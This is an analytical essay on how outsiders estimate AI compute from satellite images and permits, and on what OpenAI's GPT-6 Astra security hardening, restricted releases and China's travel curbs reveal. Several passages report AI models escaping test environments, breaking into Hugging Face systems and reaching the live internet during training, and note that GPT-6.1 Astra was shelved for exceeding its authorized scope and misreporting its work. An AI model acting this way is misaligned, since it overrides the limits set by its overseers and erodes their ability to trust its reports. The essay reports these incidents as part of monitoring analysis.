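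It also matters who would lose money if the plan failed. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the site at $31.2 billion, most of it for hardware, so Oracle and its lenders bear a large part of what looks like OpenAI's sunk cost. The investment shows that Oracle expects demand for the chips, but it is weaker evidence of how firmly OpenAI has committed to any use of them.

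### Reading a site from satellite images and permits

Outsiders know what is running at Abilene mainly because Epoch AI and a few others check the announcements against physical evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers start from news reports, company statements, social media and existing databases, then search satellite images for the exact location. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

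Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: rows of fans outside the building or on its roof to remove heat, a line of backup diesel generators along the walls, and an electrical substation nearby. Local permits can provide details that images don't show. In the United States, an operator normally needs an air-quality permit for the generators, and the application may include their number and capacity, blueprints, and the name of the facility's owner.

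Cooling gives the first estimate of size. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because lights and power supplies also give off heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and used the model to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost the same capacity. When the researchers know how many chips a site has, they multiply that number by the power each chip's server draws, and they trust this second method more.

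Most estimates are less exact than the one for Omaha. Epoch AI thinks its figure for IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, it counted five ordinary data centers and a tent as part of an AI cluster until an industry expert pointed out the mistake. The correction lowered the projected computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

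Some large sites are hard to spot. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. A year earlier, the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are often public.

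Satellite images are most useful when they show that a project is not following its announced schedule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of Musk's Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. But according to the same study, satellite images cannot show chips. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from such images.

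A bluffer could exploit that blind spot by building a data center without the chips. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to the building, land and utilities. A convincing shell would therefore cost about a third as much as a working data center, or $1.2 billion for a 100 MW decoy. That is far more than it costs to fake secrecy by halting publication, and the owner would also have to run the cooling fans to make the site look active. Observers are much more likely to be misled by a real data center that is half empty.

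### From megawatts to operations

Power is useful to an observer because it sets a rough limit on how much computing a site can do. Colossus 2 has an estimated 946 MW of IT power. If each H100-class chip needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network around it, then:

946,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW per chip ≈ 730,000 chips

Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at best, that the work keeps it at 40% of that rate, and that the site runs for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

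730,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 operations

Nobody has measured any of these inputs at Colossus 2. The power figure alone could be off by a factor of 1.4, which gives a range of 1.8 to 3.5 × 10^27. That figure is also a capacity, so the real draw may be lower. According to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*, the consultancy SemiAnalysis saw a possible power shortfall of more than 300 MW at the site. The 40% is a guess about how well the software keeps the chips busy, and the calculation assumes that every chip works on the same job for the full 100 days.

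The largest simplification is in the chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a SpaceX filing that lists at least 440,000 processors of newer types. Each does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the institute rates the site at 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 performs at about 2 × 10^15 a second, while the rate of 10^15 used above is closer to its speed with 16-bit numbers. Using Epoch AI's figures with the same 40% and 100 days gives a total of 7.6 × 10^27, three times as much. An analyst who compares two sites has to use the same assumptions for both, or the difference between the results may come entirely from those assumptions.

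Even the lower results are very large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. On the first set of assumptions, Colossus 2 would pass the highest limit in 40 days and the lowest in about an hour.

The total number of operations would be the same whether the chips trained one frontier model, trained a thousand small ones or answered customers' questions. It therefore shows only that somebody at the site could carry out a frontier-scale project. Colossus 2's three users are SpaceX's own AI business, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor, and an outside observer cannot tell how they divide its capacity.

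### Underused data centers in China

Even an estimate of scale misleads if the chips are missing or idle. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that many of the AI data centers China had rushed to build over the previous two years stood unused, citing claims in two Chinese technology outlets that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. This press estimate is now dated, but it describes a clear false positive. Investors and local officials had paid for land, buildings and sometimes chips, but the expected customers did not come.

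Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is better documented and shows how an observer might detect some of this. It is one of the Chinese sites that Epoch AI follows. After an official ceremony in October 2023, crews began clearing land in three zones at once. Only two of them later got the heavy cooling that AI chips need, so an analyst who had counted all three as AI capacity in 2023 would have overestimated the project. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* notes that in March 2026 one new building had cooling towers but no visible water vapor above them, and a crane still stood over it. Epoch AI did not mark the building as operational until May, when satellite images showed cars parked in front and colored smears on the fans, caused by their movement.

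Spinning fans show that something inside is producing heat, but not how many racks are full. To estimate that, Epoch AI uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding development area. An analyst who assumed the buildings were full would overestimate their capacity by nearly a third. The 76% also counts only whether racks hold equipment, which may be mostly idle. Horinger is modest in any case, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

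The gap between 80% idle and 76% occupied suggests that use varies widely from place to place or has improved since early 2025, but the published figures don't show which. Either way, a finished data center is weak evidence of deployment in China, because local governments there complete such buildings with or without customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which requires sellers of chips and computing time to check who their buyers are.

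Analysts can also underestimate an idle data center. Its owner could put it to use without further construction, so an analyst who has dismissed it as a failed investment may not notice when somebody starts using it. The signs would be new fan movement, fuller car parks and a jump in electricity use.

### Beijing Military City

US intelligence officials think a 1,500-acre construction site about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing is a command center. The Financial Times reported on the site in early 2025, and the Tribune's *Satellite images reveal China's wartime military complex in Beijing* repeats its findings. Work seems to have begun in mid-2024, and deep holes at the site may be for bunkers to protect Chinese leaders in a war. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, saw several possible underground facilities joined by possible passageways but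 said he needed more data to be sure. He also counted at least 100 cranes over five square kilometers, according to Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center*. Reporters who visited saw no military presence, but signs forbade drones and photography, and guards would not discuss the project.

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a post in a personal newsletter, Atlantic Council senior fellow Joe Webster suggests that the site might be more than a command center. He argues that it would be a good place to hide a data center for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A command center gives the state a reason to post guards and build underground, where satellites cannot see. By Webster's figures, the site is more than ten times the size of the campus Meta had planned in Louisiana, and it has room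 to grow. A nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. He adds that developers benefit from training a model at a single huge site, because chips in separate cities lose time exchanging data.

These are reasons the site would suit such a project, but they aren't evidence that it exists, as Webster acknowledges. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, though he calls his review preliminary and non-specialist. A command center would also be large, guarded and partly underground, so those features are about equally likely under either explanation, and the lake doesn't favor either one because it was already there.

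Webster also remarks that a government committed to a secret program would try to hide the evidence. That is true, so a satellite image that shows nothing offers only limited reassurance. But if missing cooling equipment does not count against the theory, finding some could hardly count for it, since a competent government would have hidden that too. An analyst has to decide beforehand which traces even a careful builder would struggle to hide. For a site on the scale Webster imagines, they would include a power supply far beyond what a bunker needs, a route for the waste heat, and deliveries of hundreds of thousands of chips.

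The chips are the hardest of these to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted about 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million of them to China. A secret campus with half a million chips would take almost half of China's supply, and Chinese companies competing for the same chips would probably notice the shortage. Smuggled or uncounted chips could make up some of the shortfall, but nobody has published evidence that chips were diverted to the site. Until someone does, the command center explains everything the images show.

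### How outsiders might find undeclared compute

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, ask how small a data center can get before outsiders lose track of it. They treat this as a technical question for governments that want to enforce an AI agreement, and they leave out legal obstacles. An intelligence analyst without such an agreement would have the same tools but less cooperation.

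Heat is the most useful trace because no method of concealment eliminates it. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW. It could fit in 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of those at or below that size. An automated classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data center above 10 MW in its sample of satellite images but missed all four below 10 MW. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and an entire 100-chip installation fits in a 12-meter container.

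A data center built underground still has to release its heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water carries off about 2.4 megajoules, so a 100 MW site that relied on evaporation alone would use roughly 3,600 cubic meters of water a day. A lake or river can absorb the heat without a vapor plume, in which case observers can measure the water's temperature instead.

Electricity records are a second way to look for hidden data centers. Most businesses use less power at night, while a data center draws nearly the same amount around the clock. So do smelters, paper mills and chip factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. A utility can see a steady 10 MW load but can't tell from it what the customer is doing. The method also depends on the utility's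 help, which a state running a secret program would refuse. A site with its own gas plant would not appear in grid records, though its turbines and pipeline might show up in satellite images.

Investigators can also use sales records to estimate how many chips could be hidden. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and their key components, so investigators can compare how many chips exist with how many have a known owner. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That would set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, since a million chips is about the size of Colossus 2. It also doesn't cover declared chips that their owner has secretly put to another use.

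Informants can reveal what the other methods cannot, including a site's purpose. Builders, electricians, chip dealers and researchers each know part of it, and several proposed agreements include whistleblower protection, staff interviews and monitoring of where researchers work. A smaller facility employs fewer people who might talk. Secrecy during planning is too common to mean much by itself. OpenAI had used non-disclosure agreements with public officials when negotiating for land, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reported in November 2026 that the company would stop doing so for future sites. An owner might also hide a finished site for fear of sabotage by a rival.

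Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders combining these methods could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that researchers have barely examined how well someone determined to hide a site could do so.

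A site at the lower end would be small by 2026 standards but still useful. Under the assumptions used for Colossus 2, 10,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days and pass the lowest of the proposed training limits in three days. A developer may also need less compute than outsiders assume, as DeepSeek's models suggested, to many people's surprise. Running a finished model for a narrow military purpose could take even less.

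An actor that needed more could divide the work among several small sites. The delays that Webster describes would then slow the work, although Koopmanschap and Barten note that new training methods need less communication between chips. Each extra site would also need its own power, cooling, technicians and cover story for the neighbors.

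## Hardened security and restricted release: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

Measuring a data center doesn't tell an outsider which model it runs. Security measures may point to a specific model, because a developer can tighten them around just one. In August 2026, OpenAI publicly restricted its own work on an unreleased model called Astra, and 27 days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. The threshold here is a commitment to deploy. In August, other explanations fitted most of the restrictions just as well, even if they look like preparation for a release in hindsight.

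### What the Critical level requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, by which it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

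- It can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. The halt could be brief, since OpenAI only has to specify these measures to end it. An internal committee recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. A committee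 of the board can review the decision, but only the full board can reverse it.

OpenAI would have to guard a Critical model in the laboratory "whatever the plans for release", even if it meant to use the model only for its own research or abandon it. Internal hardening is therefore weak evidence of deployment, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Protection against misuse by outside customers is stronger evidence, because a developer has little reason to train a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards) unless outsiders will use it.

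### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI was publicly promoting Astra's abilities by 2 August. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced that Sunday that the model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems, at a cost of about $2,000 each.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. It was introducing isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training.

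An outsider could infer from this that OpenAI thought the model was dangerous and planned to release it. The post mentioned testing safeguards to prepare them for a deployment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the company had voluntarily disclosed its plan to delay the release. But OpenAI had never given a release date, so outsiders could not measure the delay or tell whether it was short or indefinite.

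OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. The release came 16 days later, although an analyst reading the disclosure could reasonably have concluded that it was months away.

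OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The post also said that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August and planned to make Astra available soon.

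It also contained the clearest evidence so far that OpenAI meant the model for outside users. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI would have had no reason to warn customers if it planned to keep the model to itself. This evidence is good for telling a planned release from internal use, but it came late, since OpenAI was by then openly saying that it would release the model.

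The rollout began on 3 September. Organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program came first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders later. From 3 September, OpenAI also monitored all of its customers' use of Astra with tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says takes significant compute. By the end of the month, it was building further products on the model. The change log of Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model (OpenAI, 2026), has an entry for 29 September on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Building new products on a model makes it harder to withdraw, so this is better evidence of commitment than anything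 OpenAI did in August.

### The Hugging Face breach and other reasons to tighten security

OpenAI had a separate reason to improve its security that summer. In July, its agents escaped from a test environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved; Fortune (2026) reports that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

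Much of the hardening followed from this breach. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. At the Black Hat security conference, in the same week as the 7 August statement, an OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The slowdown had therefore begun before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, and cannot all be attributed to Astra.

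OpenAI's accounts differ in emphasis. The 18 August post gives both the breach and Astra as reasons for slowing down, while the 1 September post says the two-week pause followed the breach and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction. The trade press still linked them to the breach, as in Maundrill's headline, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026).

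An analyst can partly separate the two causes by what each measure covers. After the breach, OpenAI required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, on any model at least as capable as Sol. On 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The breach explains the general rule, but only the concern about Astra explains the extension.

An analyst can also consider what each measure is for. An escape by the company's own agents is a good reason to isolate networks and monitor agents. It is a weaker reason to encrypt saved copies of a model, which mainly protects against theft, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI trained Astra to refuse strangers who ask for help with hacking. The breach explains most of the August measures, and some of the rest would also suit a model used only inside the company.

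The pause also had commercial and personal motives. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings and faced a voluntary federal review of their models. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused, though he also thought the effort was sincere. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not always act as their developers intended.

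Anthropic's conduct shows how much the decision to pause depended on each company's judgment. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, but on 14 August it said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A few days earlier, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Tightens Security Measures for Astra Model as Anthropic Eases Restrictions* (2026) had described Anthropic as loosening some limits on its Fable model. The lack of a pause at one company was therefore poor evidence that its model was less capable or further from release.

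### Safeguards that come before proof

Developers have several times adopted safeguards before confirming that a model had the capability in question. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include tighter controls against theft of the model's weights and filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but said it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models.

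Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. In June 2025 it had publicly set out the safeguards it was strengthening as its models approached the High level. The August 2026 statement on Astra cites that episode as a precedent.

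In these cases, hardening shows that a developer has serious doubts about whether its model is safe, but it doesn't prove that the model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra in 25 days. Anthropic and OpenAI released the two 2025 systems with their doubts unresolved.

All three systems reached customers, and both of the 2025 systems did so on the day their developers announced the safeguards. But the cases are a biased sample, which probably makes precautionary safeguards look like a stronger sign of deployment than they are. Companies explain their safeguards when they release a model and have less reason to describe the protections around one they drop.

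### Restricted release as a warning and as advertising

A developer that limits access to a model also signals that the model is powerful, so the restriction can look like publicity. OpenAI attracted this suspicion in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth of that size. It said it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher then at Nvidia, accused the company of creating hype and fear while preventing others from reproducing its work. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own model of the same size. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

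In April 2026, Anthropic went further and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. The program, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. Skeptics again suspected marketing. The security firm AISLE reported that small, openly available models could recognize some of the same flaws when shown the relevant code, although finding them unaided in a large program is harder. In June, Anthropic released a safer version to the public, and its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it.

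Asking what a developer gave up by restricting a model is more useful than asking whether the restriction was sincere or good publicity, since it can be both. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so withholding GPT-2 cost it almost no revenue. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market for about two months. OpenAI gave up fairly little with Astra, because it held back only the advanced cyber functions and planned to sell the model to ordinary customers within days. It was also welcoming customers to "the AGI era" at the time.

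A claim of danger is also more credible if outsiders can check it. OpenAI reported that Astra had found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to V8's maintainers, who can confirm whether the flaws are real. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, is weaker evidence because OpenAI ran the test itself and worried that the model had seen some of the answers.

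Restricted release has also become normal. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's assessment, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now keep their strongest cyber configurations for vetted users, so the practice no longer distinguishes an exceptional model from an ordinary new one. The public later got wider access to GPT-2 within nine months, to Mythos within two months and to Astra within days. Restricted release does show that some deployment has begun, since selected customers are already using the model, but it does not show what they are using it for. A government agency with vetted access could be testing its defenses or preparing an attack.

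### The release that did not happen

GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the earlier cases. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026, and the press expected it to go into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what work it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations that OpenAI did not name. It was better in other ways, such as being less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests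 Flag Safety Concerns*.

In mid-September an outsider would have had good reason to expect this release, because OpenAI had isolated its research networks, built monitoring for customers' use, set up the Daybreak program and released a closely related model. But it had already spent the money on all of this. Under its framework, OpenAI can reuse safeguards from one release to the next, and it expects most releases to need few new ones. Hardening is therefore most informative about the first model that requires it, because a successor's safeguards will already be in place whether or not the company releases it.

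OpenAI cancelled the release because of internal test results that outsiders could not have seen in advance, so tracking networks and access programs would not have predicted the decision. The news came out one day before the company's annual developer conference. The decision may not be final. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described "holding back" models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needs more time to meet its standards.

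### Which measures cost most to fake

A developer might want to stage security hardening to make a mediocre model look dangerous, or to look responsible before a stock market listing. How difficult this is depends on whether it has to carry out the measure or can just claim it.

| Measure | What it costs to carry out | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed research | Weeks of lost progress against competitors | Release dates, if the developer announced them beforehand |
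| Isolated networks | Engineering work and delays for many research teams | Reports by outside testers, and later incidents |
| Reassigned engineers | The product work they would otherwise have done | Job titles and conference talks |
| Monitoring of customers' use | Extra computing for as long as the service runs | Interrupted tasks |
| Refusals and limits on features | Lost sales and annoyed customers | Anyone with an account can test them |

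Slowed research is the most expensive of these to carry out. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for its leased site in Memphis, and at that rate two weeks of a large cluster costs about $575 million. OpenAI probably lost less than the rent on its idle capacity, because it could use the chips for other work, but it could not recover the time. A company could easily fake a pause, though, because the chips' power use would not reveal the lie. The main deterrent is that many employees would know, and a company that is about to sell shares takes a legal risk if it lies to investors.

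Network isolation costs less than a long pause but is harder to keep up for show, since it slows researchers every day. OpenAI estimates that the accompanying monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it covers, so a company that spent $1 billion on such use would pay about $200 million more. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of how well the work is done. On 20 September, a model in training exploited an error in OpenAI's handling of internet addresses and reached the live internet. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The isolation OpenAI had described in August was real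 enough to delay its research, but it did not fully cut the model off from the internet.

Reassigning engineers is the least informative of the three internal measures. OpenAI mentioned substantial engineering work but did not say how many people it had reassigned, and a company can change job titles quickly.

These measures are hard to use for predicting a deployment. The most burdensome one, a real pause in research, if anything suggests that a release will come later. The measures that point toward deployment are the ones customers experience, and they appear only when the release is close or has already begun.

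### Whether published commitments make hardening more informative

A published rule can make hardened security stronger evidence of a model's capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer without a rule hardens its security for 50% of the models that reach a dangerous level and 30% of those that do not. Hardening then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favor of the model being dangerous. If a rule raises the first figure to 95%, the ratio rises to about 3.2. The rule has a larger effect on the evidence from an absence of hardening, whose likelihood ratio falls from 0.71 to 0.07. With the rule in place, an observer who had put the chance that the model is dangerous at 50% would lower it to about 7% if the developer did not harden its security.

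Precaution changes the ratio for hardening more than the ratio for its absence. If the developer also hardens security whenever it cannot rule out the capability, it might do so for 60% of the models that turn out to be below the level. The ratio for hardening then drops back to about 1.6, but the ratio for its absence is still only 0.13. Under a cautious rule, the absence of hardening is therefore more useful evidence than hardening, provided that the developer follows the rule and outsiders would learn of the hardening. This does little to help predict deployment, because OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies with or without a release.

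There is reason to doubt that developers follow such rules closely. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, and two weeks later it declared Astra Critical under the 2025 definition, without mentioning a finished revision. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them.

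Outsiders can at least hold a company to what it has published. That same month, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. The group also alleged a breach of California's frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a major release. A company may suffer more if observers stop treating its next announcement as evidence.

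## Staff restrictions: China's travel controls on AI specialists

Isolated networks and encrypted weights protect a model, but the people who built it also know much of what a rival would like to learn, and a government can restrict their travel. In early 2025, Chinese officials were advising leading AI specialists not to visit the United States. By September 2026, they reportedly required some specialists, and some of their relatives, to get permission before any trip abroad. A state would probably impose the same controls whether or not it was gathering staff for a secret military project, so the controls alone don't show a commitment to weaponize, which is the threshold here.

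### What unnamed sources have reported

The Wall Street Journal first reported at the end of February 2025 that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the US. According to Timsina (2025), who relayed the Journal's account for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, officials feared that travelers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. People who still went had to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards whom they had met, according to The Standard's article of the same title. One founder had already cancelled a US trip in 2024 on Beijing's instructions. GZERO Media (2025) described the restrictions as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, with no formal ban.

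In March 2025, insiders said that DeepSeek employees who worked on AI models had to hand over their passports. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* notes that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the state gave the order, or how many of the roughly 130 employees it covered. An employer might collect passports just to stop competitors from hiring its staff.

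Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad (reprinted by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba*, 2026). Until then, some engineers at private firms had only had to report their trips. Officials were choosing whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer.

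On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. The article, reprinted in The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), also said that Beijing planned to add more people to the list over time. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule covered the families of everyone already on the list.

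All of these claims come from anonymous sources, and China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Many outlets repeated the two Bloomberg stories, so an analyst who counts headlines will count the same few sources many times. Several news organizations, reporting at different times, described steadily tightening controls, which is more reassuring than the number of headlines.

### What the published rules allow

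On 31 July 2026, China also issued a rule on entering and leaving the country, State Council Order 841, which is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. It took effect on 15 September. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focused on travel safety and paperwork and did not mention technology. However, Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a citizen from leaving who has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the article in Chinese and English.

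A Reuters report, reprinted by BNN Bloomberg as *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), opened by saying that the rules bar citizens "deemed a potential threat" to technology security, which omits the requirement for a violation. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities may not use the clause against someone merely because of their job or employer. They also find that the order creates no new general system of exit approvals. The approvals that Bloomberg described must therefore rest on another authority, and Bloomberg treated the two measures as separate.

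Order 841 still gives officials wide discretion. A ban under the technology clause has no fixed length, whereas bans for crimes abroad last from six months to three years. Under Article 6, officials must give the person written reasons unless notice might affect national security. Some people may therefore learn of a ban only at the airport, and outsiders may never learn of it. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said the world would find out how China uses the rules only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

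On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft covers the unpublished core technology of large models, for example those with at least 2 trillion parameters, and that exporters had to start registering transfers at once. If the list becomes law, more AI engineers will handle technology they could export illegally, and Article 4 could apply to them. Song and Guan already advise companies to check whether a conversation or remote access to a computer could count as a transfer.

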